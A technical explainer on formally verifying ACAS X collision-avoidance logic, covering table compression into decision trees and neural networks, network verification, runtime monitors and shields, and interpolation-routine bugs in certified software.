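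Only flight tests can show whether the simulated sensors and pilots resemble real ones. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct its simulation tools. A nine-month trial in normal operations then led to further changes in the tracking software. The scripted flights and the trial were both far too small to measure collision risk, and the scripted flights also had to keep the aircraft safely apart.

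## What changes when the table is compressed or replaced by a neural network?

Jeannin and colleagues compared the proof with a table that stores a cost for every advisory. The tables for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, may be too large for certified hardware on those aircraft, so engineers have looked for smaller ways to store the policy. Some reproduce the table's advisories exactly, while others approximate them.

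### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and ends in an action. To build one, a program starts with a list of all states and their actions. If the actions are all the same, it stops. Otherwise it picks the question that best separates the different actions, splits the states into two groups and repeats the process in each. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and programs pick each question by a rule of thumb.

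In the hand-worked example with one step left, the policy gives no advisory when the ownship is 200 ft above or below the intruder. It orders a descent when the ownship is 100 ft below, and a climb when it is level with the intruder or 100 ft above. Three yes-or-no tests reproduce this policy: whether the ownship is more than 150 ft above the intruder, more than 150 ft below it, and more than 50 ft below it.

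Such a tree gives the table's advisory at every cutpoint, so the results of the comparison at the cutpoints still hold. But the tree stores no costs, which ACAS X needs to interpolate, average over uncertain states and add the online scores. As a result, the tree and the table can differ between cutpoints. Here the tree stops ordering a climb at 150 ft, whereas the interpolated table stops at 160 ft.

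Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, present a tool that makes trees much smaller by giving up a limited amount of performance. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the tool guarantees that

|value of the tree − optimal value| ≤ ε

where the value is, for example, the probability of reaching a goal from the initial state. In one test, a robot has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and slides south 10% of the time. The tool's predecessor needed 33 nodes to reproduce the optimal policy in every state. Leaving out choices that make no difference, such as those in states the robot never reaches, reduced this to 21 nodes with no loss of performance. With ε = 0.001, five nodes were enough. That tree sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the side and then down. The tool checks the finished tree with the model checker Storm, so the guarantee does not depend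 on the shortcuts used to build it.

The guarantee concerns an average over everything that can happen from the start. A tolerance harmless for a robot may also be large for an aircraft. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model of ACAS X, the highest NMAC probability was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴, so a tree within a tolerance of 0.001 on that probability could more than double it. Even the 21-node kind of tree can differ from the table in states unreachable in the MDP but possible in real flight. Engineers would have to repeat the comparison with the proof for either kind of tree. This could take less work than the original comparison, because each path through a tree with simple questions ends in a box of states that all get the same advisory.

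### From 2 GB to a few megabytes

*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, describes two reductions in the size of the ACAS Xu tables, which initially took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the costs barely change brought the tables down to about 2 GB, or 120 million states with a cost for each of five options: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Neural networks taking up about 5 MB then replaced the 2 GB tables.

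There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the distance, two angles and two speeds as inputs and estimates the five costs. It has six layers of 50 neurons between its inputs and outputs. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by stored weights, adds them up and adds a constant. It then applies a function called a ReLU, which keeps a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero.

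A network of this shape has 13,305 stored numbers, so the 45 networks together have 598,725, about a thousandth of the 600 million in the table. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) gives their total size as 2.4 MB, which matches storage as 32-bit numbers. The 5 MB figure would match storage as 64-bit numbers.

Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are close to the table's costs, with an extra penalty when the network's lowest-cost option differs from the table's. The trained network still doesn't match the table exactly. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 smaller networks on a prototype table for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The networks took up 792 kB and gave the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of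 its 121 million states, which leaves about 6.8 million states where they gave a different one.

A comparison made for the table does not cover those states. The safe-region theorem still holds, but someone has to show again that the advisories pass its test. At the cutpoints, this only means running the network instead of looking up the table. Between cutpoints it is harder, because an interpolated cost always lies between the costs at the corners of its cell, whereas a network's output can rise or fall anywhere inside. A network that gives the same advisory at every corner may therefore give a different one inside the cell.

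ACAS Xu also orders turns, and the proved safe regions cover much less for turns than for climbs and descents. Researchers have therefore mostly checked whether its networks have specified properties, whether they agree with the table, and whether aircraft that follow them avoid collisions.

### Stated properties of single outputs

A typical property is that the network orders a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. To prove it, a program has to cover every input in a continuous range.

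If we know which neurons output zero, the rest of the network is a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and verifying such a network is NP-complete. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that made these proofs practical for the ACAS Xu networks by splitting the problem into cases only when necessary. They also wrote ten properties that became a standard test for later tools.

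The leading tools now calculate limits on each neuron's output first, and split the problem into cases only if those limits are too loose. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and output the sum of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, which shows only that the sum is at most 2. To prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5, the tool splits the range at x = 0. In each half, one neuron outputs zero, so the sum is at most 1.

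The ten properties give 186 test cases, because four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

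Checking single outputs is therefore nearly a solved problem for networks of this size. But the properties are a weak form of safety. A network can output a turn whenever the intruder is ahead, as a property requires, yet the turn may come too late or be in the wrong direction. Violating a property also does not necessarily cause a collision.

### Agreement with the table

Irfan and colleagues also tested whether their networks agree with the table between its entries. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory and covered each group with boxes that contain no entry with a different advisory. The verifier Marabou then searched each box for a point where the network gives a different advisory. If it found one, the program divided the box into four and checked each part, repeating this until each side was down to 5% of the input's full range. The result for each box is the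 share of its volume in which the network provably gives the table's advisory.

They checked 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, and the median check took 3 seconds. Five of the 50 networks needed no check because the table always gives "clear of conflict" there. For the other 45, the median share was 99.66% and the mean 97.68%. One network reached only 67.03%.

These shares are higher than the 94.4% agreement at the table's own entries, probably because the boxes leave out the areas where the advisory changes. Some disagreement is inevitable in those areas because the table does not specify exactly where the change should happen. But a small change in the state can also make a different advisory necessary there. High agreement in the interior of each region is therefore evidence against gross errors, but much weaker evidence that the network gets close decisions right.

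Agreement with the table also makes a network only as safe as the table. A network that copied run 13 of ACAS X perfectly would copy its billions of counterexamples too.

### Rounding the inputs

Jia and Rinard avoid analysing the inside of the network. They round every input to the nearest value on a fixed grid before the network receives it:

output = f(q(x))

where q rounds the state x and f is the original network. The network can then receive only a finite number of different inputs. Running it on all of them is a complete check of its outputs, whatever its size or design.

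Two networks were trained on tables from an open-source imitation of the system, because the original training data were not available. The grid has 860,672 states, from 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and four for each of two speeds. Evaluating all of them on one processor core took 0.38 seconds for a network with five layers of 50 neurons and 0.87 seconds for one with seven layers of 100. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the inside of the network, took 0.62 and 171 seconds respectively to check a single property. Rounding to the grid in flight adds about 2% to the running time.

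The method is simple, but one can still check the wrong states. For that single property, Jia and Rinard evaluated the 60 grid states inside the property's input range. But the range includes an angle of −0.4 radians, which rounds to −0.471, outside the range. By their own definition, the check should include every grid state that some input in the range rounds to, which adds 30 more states. Evaluating the whole grid avoids the problem.

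Rounding makes the controller less precise. The angles are 9 degrees apart, so the rounded angle can be off by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 1,570 ft sideways at a distance of 20,000 ft. Jia and Rinard argue that this is acceptable because ACAS Xu tables can also work by taking the nearest entry, which gave effective advisories in earlier simulations. A finer grid would reduce the error, since a network can estimate values between the table's entries. Halving all five grid steps would give about 20.3 million states, which would take about 20 seconds to check at the speed of the larger network.

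Enumeration shows which advisory the controller gives for each grid state, but rounding to the grid doesn't change the aircraft's actual state. All the states that round to the same grid state get the same advisory, so a safety proof has to show that the advisory is safe in all of them.

### The aircraft and the network together

A closed-loop check follows the aircraft and the controller over time. Irfan and colleagues did this for their sXu networks by working forwards:

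1. Divide the state space into cells and start with all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each cell, use ReluVal to find every advisory the network might give somewhere inside it.
3. Calculate where each of these advisories could take the aircraft in one second, and mark every cell that this area touches.
4. Repeat until a marked cell contains an NMAC or no new cells appear.

The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, because it marks a whole cell as reached even if the aircraft can enter only one corner of it. If it marks no cell that contains a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the system is safe in the model. The ownship flew at 186 ft/s and the intruder at 142 ft/s throughout. The result was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but the proof succeeded with 34.6 million. The verifier took about four hours per network.

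Irfan and colleagues then repeated the calculation for the original table and for aircraft whose turn rates are slightly off. The numbers below are the horizontal separations the method could guarantee when the aircraft reach the same altitude. Ruling out an NMAC requires at least 500 ft.

| Largest error in turn rate | Network | Table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| 0.1 degrees per second | 819 ft | 410 ft |
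| 0.2 degrees per second | 475 ft | 280 ft |

The network's guarantees are better, but they are only lower limits on separation, so they do not prove that the network keeps aircraft further apart. The result does show that an imperfect copy of a table can be easier to prove safe than the table itself. The proof is also fragile, since an error of 0.2 degrees per second in the turn rates is enough to make it fail.

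Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in ten encounters at equal altitude, but only for small ranges of starting positions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted the full range of speeds and directions. They rounded the state as Jia and Rinard do, and worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the NMAC states into small sets. At the coarsest setting, there are 4 squares for the ownship's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 headings, 5 previous commands and 2 kinds of vertical motion, which makes 1,267,200 sets.
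2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the network on every grid state in that earlier set, and discard those where it would have given a different command.
4. Repeat with the remaining states. If none remain, no path leads to that collision. If a path goes back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft, where the system is not yet active, the rounded controller is unsafe.
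5. Fly that path again with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, use a finer grid and search again.

The search usually found real collisions of the original networks in less than a minute. The model made collisions easier to avoid by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. In one case, the ownship was already moving out of the path of an intruder catching up from behind, and the network turned it back into the path. In another, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

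Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so it is possible that the original table has some of these flaws too.

They proved the rounded controller safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes for 3.7 million sets on a server with 128 virtual processors. The result has little practical use, because 1,000 ft/s is about 680 mph, faster than an airliner cruises. For speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the search again found a collision.

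The proof also checks for an NMAC only once a second. If the ownship and an intruder meet head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, they are within 500 ft of each other for less than half a second, so an NMAC can begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time.

Random simulation would have missed the more extreme cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, about 11 in a million ended in an NMAC. The fastest ownship in those NMACs flew at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a case at 882 ft/s. When one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, only about one simulation in 21 million ended in an NMAC.

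Collisions were much more common in simulation when the intruder turned. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated a million encounters at equal altitude for each kind of intruder. Eight ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, and between 411 and 599 when it kept turning at a constant rate. They judged that the tools of the time could not produce a full proof for the unrounded networks. Closed-loop tools have their own yearly competition, which Sasaki et al. (2026) describe as complementary to the one for tools that check single outputs.

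### Moving a dL proof to a network

If a theorem already covers the aircraft's motion, there is no need to follow the aircraft step by step. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a dL theorem about a permissive controller, such as the safe-region theorem for ACAS X. From the theorem they generate a formula for the outputs permitted in each state. They use a network verifier to search the proof's invariant for a state where the network's output violates the formula. If there is none, the network does only what the permissive controller could do, so the aircraft in the model stays safe for unlimited time.

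Safe regions have curved borders, but network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines and divide the inputs into pieces that a verifier can handle. For ACAS X this gave about 19,000 problems, whereas a simple expansion of the formula could have given up to 39 trillion. A violation that the verifier reports may result only from the straight-line approximation. An SMT solver can test for this by checking the original curved formula exactly, because the network is linear in a small region around any violation.

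They applied this to networks for a simplified vertical system with nine advisories, against an intruder in level flight. Like Jeannin and colleagues' basic theorem, the check leaves out "clear of conflict". The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each, but those for the other six previous advisories failed. Listing all the failures took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and gave 5,259 to 49,428 regions of unsafe states.

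These failures are more serious than most of the counterexamples in the table. The invariant contains only states where the current advisory is safe, so in every failure the network switches away from an advisory that would have prevented an NMAC in the model. In one example, the pilot is following an instruction to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more when the network switches to a descent instruction, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. The condition does not account for later corrections, so in other cases one might still help. The passes are also limited, since a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found failures after "do not climb" and "do not descend" too.

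Networks that learn by trial and error may follow a proved rule even less well. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a small network for a two-dimensional game in which the intruder tries to hit the ownship. They divided the states into 23.2 million cubes. Only 185,000 of these (0.8%) needed checking, because in these critical cubes the next action decides whether the ownship can still be sure of escaping. The network provably chose a safe action in 21,400 of them, and more than 90% of the other critical cubes contained a counterexample. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube, which may explain why the network learned so little about them.

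### Keeping part of the table

In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid design that uses the network in regions where engineers can verify it and the table everywhere else. The onboard software first determines which kind of region the current state is in, then runs the network or looks up the stored entry.

The saving depends on how much of the table has to stay. For Irfan and colleagues' networks, keeping the costs for the 5.6% of states where the network disagrees with the table would take about 136 MB, some 170 times the networks' size. Storing only the advisory for those states, plus one bit per state to mark where the network applies, would take about 18 MB, but the online scores would then have no costs to correct. Both figures count only disagreements at the table's entries, and covering the areas between entries would take more.

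The design also treats the table as the standard of safety, even where the table itself has counterexamples. The regions that Teuber and colleagues list would better show where a fallback is necessary, as they suggest. In their case the fallback need not be a table, since keeping the current advisory is already proved safe there.

### Different arithmetic in the proof and on the aircraft

Many network verifiers treat the weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the calculation. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart, whereas 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Two processors that add the same weighted inputs in different orders can therefore produce slightly different costs, and may select different advisories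 if two advisories have almost the same cost.

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. The increases, 12 and 18, equal the numbers of proofs that these tools reported on a benchmark where every property has a deliberately hidden counterexample. The strict rule seems to have counted false proofs as correct because of tiny rounding differences. The ACAS Xu results were the same under both rules.

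Some networks compute with low-precision whole numbers to save memory and time, which makes their results differ more from exact arithmetic. A proof then has to model the rounding. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that verifying these networks with the rounding included is PSPACE-hard, and so believed to be harder than NP-complete problems.

If the rounding errors have a known limit, a verifier can allow for them by requiring that every unsafe advisory scores worse than the best one by at least that much. Jia and Rinard's enumeration needs no such margin if it runs the same calculation on the same software and hardware as the deployed network, because it then records the actual outputs, including any rounding. But their experiment evaluated many states at once to save time, while an aircraft evaluates one at a time, and a numerical library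 may add the terms in a different order in each case and so round differently.

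## Can the proved rule be enforced while the system runs?

An onboard monitor only has to check the aircraft's current state, whereas a comparison in advance has to cover every state the aircraft might meet, including those between cutpoints. Before an advisory reaches the pilot, the monitor evaluates the safe-region formula for it and, if the advisory fails, replaces it with one that passes. The formula applies to any state, so the gaps between cutpoints are no longer a problem. At the speed of the 2016 comparison, one check takes about half a millisecond on one processor core, a small fraction of the one second between ACAS X decisions.

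### Three places for the rule

Jeannin and colleagues proposed three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X, and in 2015 they were discussing them with the developers.

**A prohibitive cost in the optimisation.** The optimiser adds a very large cost to each advisory in states outside that advisory's safe region. This is the most direct way to use the proof in the design, but it doesn't settle how large the cost should be. The optimiser can plan around the rule, for example by alerting earlier to avoid states with few safe options. However, the rule applies only at cutpoints. A cost of 1,000,000 at one corner of a cell adds 10,000 to the interpolated cost where that corner has a weight of 1%, which could rule out the advisory in nearly the whole cell. An unsafe area that fits between the corners would add no cost.

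**A monitor on the final advisory** would replace any advisory that breaks the proved rule. Jeannin and colleagues consider this approach conceptually clean, with strong guarantees for the finished system as long as the hybrid model's assumptions hold. Its drawback is that it adds another decision-making component. Because the monitor acts last, it also checks advisories that the online scores have changed. But its replacement could conflict with a coordination message already sent to the other aircraft, so the check would have to come before the message.

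**A new online score** adds a penalty in flight to any advisory not known to be safe. This fits easily into ACAS X, which already uses online scores routinely. But someone has to choose the size of the penalty and find out how it interacts with the other scores. In an earlier example, only a descent was provably safe, but the intruder's message ruled descents out. One penalty would then count against the descent and another against every alternative, and the larger penalty would determine which advisory the system issued.

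### One decision with a monitor

The encounter from run 13 in which "do not climb" leads to a separation of 32 ft shows how a monitor would work. The example assumes that the pilot reacts at once.

1. The tracking software reports an intruder 4,000 ft ahead and 600 ft above, closing at 200 ft/s and descending at 25 ft/s. The ownship is climbing at 33 ft/s.
2. The table gives "do not climb" the lowest cost.
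3. The monitor evaluates the formula. In this encounter, "do not climb" is safe only if the intruder is more than 730 ft above, so the check fails.
4. The monitor tests the other advisories. "Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" is safe if the intruder is less than 775 ft above, and "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more" is safe if it is more than 309 ft above. Both pass.
5. The pilot receives whichever of the passing advisories has the lowest cost in the table.
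6. A second later, the cycle starts again with a new state.

Step 5 matters because the formula does not rank the advisories that pass. If the intruder levels off early, a climb can lead to an NMAC that a descent would prevent, and the table's costs reflect how likely that is. A monitor with a fixed fallback, such as "always climb", would discard that information.

### Checking the world as well as the controller

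*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives monitors from a proved dL model. The monitors also check whether the world still behaves as the model assumes.

The running example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. A controller chooses the flow f into or out of the tank at least once every ε seconds. A monitor that checks whether x is at most m is useless, because the tank has already overflowed when the check fails. Likewise, an alarm set to 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically would sound during the near mid-air collision (NMAC). The monitor has to check the flow before it is applied, by requiring that f is at most (m − x)/ε. If the maximum level is 1, the current level is 0.6 and the controller acts at least once every 2 seconds, the inflow may be at most 0.2 per second.

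ModelPlex derives such conditions from the formula

⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺)

Here α is one pass through the model's loop, x stands for all its variables, and x⁺ for their next measured values. Angle brackets in dL mean "after at least one possible run". The formula is therefore true if the model could have produced the observed change. Evaluating it directly would be too slow, so KeYmaera X reduces it beforehand, by proof, to plain arithmetic. For the tank, the result is

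−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε and x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ and x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

where t⁺ is the time since the last decision. These formulas are short enough to evaluate in real time. A monitor for the decisions of a cruise control has 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and KeYmaera X derived it in about 3 seconds.

Mitsch and Platzer use three kinds of monitor:

- A controller monitor checks a chosen action before it takes effect.
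- A model monitor checks whether the latest change in the measurements fits the model.
- A prediction monitor checks whether the chosen action would still be safe if the real system departed from the model by up to a given amount. In the example above, allowing for an unplanned inflow of up to 0.05 per second lowers the limit from 0.2 to 0.15.

In the simulation, the controller ordered too much inflow after 4 seconds. The controller monitor rejected the order before it took effect, and the fallback drained some water instead. After 12 seconds the controller's choice was acceptable, but an unplanned inflow of 0.05 per second began. The controller monitor could not detect this. The model monitor detected it at the next check, 2 seconds later, while the tank still had enough room for the fallback to work.

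Simplex, an older design, also switches from an unverified controller to a trusted one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs in that it derives its monitors from the verified model, proves them correct and checks the physical behaviour too.

A departure from the model is harder to repair than a bad decision. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that a fallback preserves safety if it replaces a bad action before the action takes effect. For a departure from the model, their theorem requires the fallback to start from the last state that fitted the model. A monitor can detect the departure only after it has happened, so a safety margin has to cover the delay.

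For ACAS X, a model monitor would check the assumption that the intruder is steady. Suppose that in the earlier worked encounter, the intruder 250 ft above starts to climb at 10 ft/s just as the ownship is told to climb. The safety theorem lets the system keep its present advisory without another test, because a steady intruder would stay in the safe region. But a second later, at the intruder's new speed, the climb is safe only if the intruder is less than about 130 ft above, and it is 256 ft above. A descent still passes the safety test easily, so there is time to reverse the advisory.

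This assumes the system can detect the change. Transponders report altitude in coarse steps, so a climb of 10 ft/s may not appear in the reported altitude for several seconds.

Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 method allows for such errors if they have a known limit Δ. The controller may choose only actions that are safe for every true state within Δ of the measurement. The monitor checks whether true states within that range could have produced the readings. If it compares only the two latest readings, it can miss a gradual change. Suppose the model assumes a constant speed, measured to within 5 ft/s, and the readings are 200, 210 and 220 ft/s. A true speed of 205 ft/s fits the first two readings and 215 ft/s fits the last two, but no single speed fits all three. Over n steps, the undetected change can grow to 2Δ(n + 1), or 110 ft/s after ten steps in this example. To catch such changes, the method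 keeps a running estimate of the range that must contain the true value. In this example, that range becomes empty at the third reading.

### Shields when some risk is unavoidable

A shield does the same job for an MDP. It checks each action a policy proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. A classical shield allows only actions that do not raise the lowest achievable probability of failure. If failure is completely avoidable, this guarantees safety and never interferes with a safe policy.

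Some risk nearly always remains in collision avoidance, which makes a classical shield very strict. In the hand-worked example with two steps left and both aircraft at the same height, giving no advisory leads to a collision with probability 1/8, and climbing with probability 1/16. The shield would block "no advisory" and force an alert, even if the designers considered 1/8 acceptable.

A common alternative, the δ-shield, allows actions that raise the risk by a limited factor. But it checks each step separately, so small risks can add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with two optional risks in succession. The failure probability is 0.1 if the policy takes neither, 0.19 if it takes one and 0.271 if it takes both. With a limit of 0.2, one risk is acceptable but two are not. A δ-shield calculates the same increase, from 0.1 to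 0.19, at both steps, so it either allows both risks or blocks both. To allow only one, a shield has to record whether the policy has already taken a risk.

No shield, even one with memory, can always both guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and leave every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small MDP that moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and one that causes certain failure. With a limit of 1/2, a policy that chooses the fatal action in only one state is acceptable, but a policy that chooses it in both is not, because it always fails. The shield observes only the state that occurred, so it has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. If it allows the fatal action in both states, it fails to enforce the limit, and if it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with an acceptable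 policy.

The designers therefore have to decide where to allow risk. Heck and colleagues define a saturated shield as a safe shield that cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe, and prove that such a shield always exists. In the example, a saturated shield could allow the fatal action in one state and block it in the other.

To approximate such a shield in practice, their program starts with the classical one and goes through a log of earlier decisions. It adds each decision to those the shield allows if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The program can also learn during operation, but it may update the shield only between runs. Heck and colleagues show that updating it during a run can allow unsafe policies.

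In a test on a simulated delivery drone, the policy ignored safety and failed with probability 0.24. With the failure probability limited to 0.2, the classical shield allowed 21% of the policy's actions. The shield built from a log allowed 66%, with a failure probability of exactly 0.2. One version of the δ-shield allowed every action and so exceeded the limit. Even the slowest shield tested answered about 700 queries a second.

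These guarantees require a completely known MDP. For ACAS X, a shield based on the optimiser's own MDP would also contain the same errors about pilots and intruders. The ACAS X table is fixed before flight, so a model checker can calculate its collision probability directly. Shields are more useful for a policy that is unknown in advance or still learning.

### A neural network on the highway

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the dL approach to a published case study of a self-driving car. They proved that the car never collides with another car in the same lane, however long the trip, provided that it makes a decision at least every T seconds. The result holds however the other car accelerates or brakes within its physical limits, even if the controlled car has weaker brakes.

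If the controlled car is behind, the main condition is that it would stop short of the other car even if both braked:

x + v²/(2b) + L < y + u²/(2B)

Here x and v are the position and speed of the car behind, y and u those of the car in front, and L is the length of a car. The braking rate b is the weakest that the car behind can count on, and B is the strongest possible for the car in front. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with b = 4 m/s² and B = 5 m/s². The car behind needs 112.5 m to stop and the car in front needs 90 m, so the gap between them has to exceed 22.5 m if the car behind brakes at once. If it keeps its speed until its next decision, up to a second later, the gap has to exceed 52.5 m.

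The controller was a neural network that chose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues first searched for unsafe decisions with the method that Teuber and colleagues had used for ACAS X, and found 14,917 regions containing them. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes with normal traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

They then used the ModelPlex condition to control the same network in two ways. A monitor replaced any unsafe action with braking, and a shield selected the network's most preferred action among those that satisfy the condition. The monitor was a Python version of the approach that Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) developed in *VeriPhy* to produce verified machine code. The original network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 simulated runs with a braking car in front. With either the monitor or the shield it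 never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. The shield interfered a little less. The shielded car held its speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitored car never did.

The simulator differed from the written specification in several ways:

- In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the supplied configuration, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore got a new target of 15 m/s and sped up.
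- The specification allows for weak brakes, but the simulator always used full braking power.
- The simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

Prebet and colleagues corrected the actions and trained new networks, but they still had to loosen the monitoring. The shield is meant to act only while the surroundings match the model, and the simulator matched it so rarely that the shield would have been off most of the time. They therefore checked only whether the state was inside the proof's invariant, with wider speed limits. The absence of crashes is therefore strong test evidence, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that crashes cannot happen in this simulator.

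Training a second network with more emergency stops removed all crashes from 1,000 test runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions. In 221 of the simulated crashes from these regions, the car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator's time steps were too coarse. With finer steps, braking prevented the crash, but the network's own choice still led to one in almost all of the 221 cases.

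### When there is no safe alternative

An aircraft cannot fall back on braking to a stop, as a car nearly always can. In the basic ACAS X theorem, the fallback is to keep the current advisory, which stays safe as long as both aircraft behave as the model assumes. At the start of an encounter there is no advisory to keep, so the system depends on the test for "clear of conflict" to force an alert in time.

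If an encounter begins too late for that, or the intruder manoeuvres, the aircraft may enter an unresolvable state, where no replacement advisory is provably safe. The monitor should then pass on the table's advisory, which at least has the lowest expected cost.

A monitor can also intervene too often. If it enforced the simple safe condition, it would replace many mild first advisories that ACAS X could have corrected later. Accounting for measurement errors makes the condition even stricter. The safeable condition suits a monitor much better because it allows for later corrections.

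Engineers would have to simulate the complete system with the monitor, and count the additional alerts and reversals, to find out how often it would intervene in flight. A monitor that replaces an advisory in one second and accepts a different one in the next could cause the changes of instruction that the optimiser's penalties are meant to prevent. Passing the replacement back to the table as the current advisory would help, because the table would then penalise reversing it.

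## How does the guarantee reach the software that is certified?

A table or monitor is installed on the aircraft as data and machine code. Jeannin and colleagues checked the table's advisories with their own lookup program, but a manufacturer writes its own, compiles it and installs it with a copy of the table. An error in any of these steps can produce an advisory that nobody checked.

### Errors in a short routine

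A lookup routine may be only a few dozen lines long, but it is easy to get wrong. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and their suppliers, publishes a standard for such routines in car software, the *Specification of Floating Point Interpolation Library* (2025). Its revision history records several corrections.

The edition of December 2011, AUTOSAR's *Specification of Floating Point Interpolation Routines*, interpolates along one axis with

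result = V[i] + (V[i + 1] − V[i]) × ratio

Here V is the list of stored values, i is the position of the last axis point at or below the input, and the ratio is the fraction of the way from that point to the next. The standard's sample table has axis points 0, 10, 26, 36 and 64, with the values 1, 12, 17, 11 and 6. Counting from zero, an input of 20 gives i = 1 and a ratio of 0.625, so the result is 12 + 5 × 0.625 = 15.125. An input of 64 or more gives i = 4 and a ratio of 0, so the formula reads V[5], which does not exist.

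The routine usually returns the right answer, because it multiplies the value it reads there by zero. But if the bits at that address represent infinity, the result is "not a number". If the processor protects that part of the memory, the program may stop. AUTOSAR corrected the error for one-axis tables in March 2013 and for two-axis tables that October. The routines now return V[i] directly if the ratio is zero.

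The 2011 edition also contained a wrong formula for two-axis tables. If the input is exactly on a grid value of y but between two grid values of x, the routine should interpolate in x. The formula used the ratio for y, which is zero in this case, so halfway between entries of 10 and 20 it gave 10 instead of 15. Testing every grid point would miss this error because no interpolation takes place there. Testing random points would almost certainly miss it too, because a random y is hardly ever exactly on the grid. The error can still occur in use, because many sensors report in steps and their readings can fall exactly on a grid value.

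One formula in the 2025 edition still looks wrong. The three-axis routine, which AUTOSAR added in November 2022, treats the table as a stack of two-axis slices and interpolates between neighbouring slices. To find the second slice, the formula moves forward by one entry instead of one slice. If every entry is 0 in one slice and 100 in the next, the result halfway between them should be 50, but the formula gives 0 nearly everywhere. This has no effect at grid points, but programmers would probably notice it in their first tests.

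Errors of this kind matter for ACAS X because the comparison with the proof covered only the cutpoints. A routine could agree with the proof at all 649 billion cutpoints and still be wrong in almost every state the aircraft encounters in flight.

Inputs can also cause mistakes. AUTOSAR's routines replace a value beyond the end of an axis with the last value on it. A collision avoidance table whose heights end at 8,000 ft would then treat an intruder 12,000 ft above as if it were 8,000 ft above, and a proof for 8,000 ft does not cover that encounter. The routines also do not detect invalid arguments, such as a negative number of axis points.

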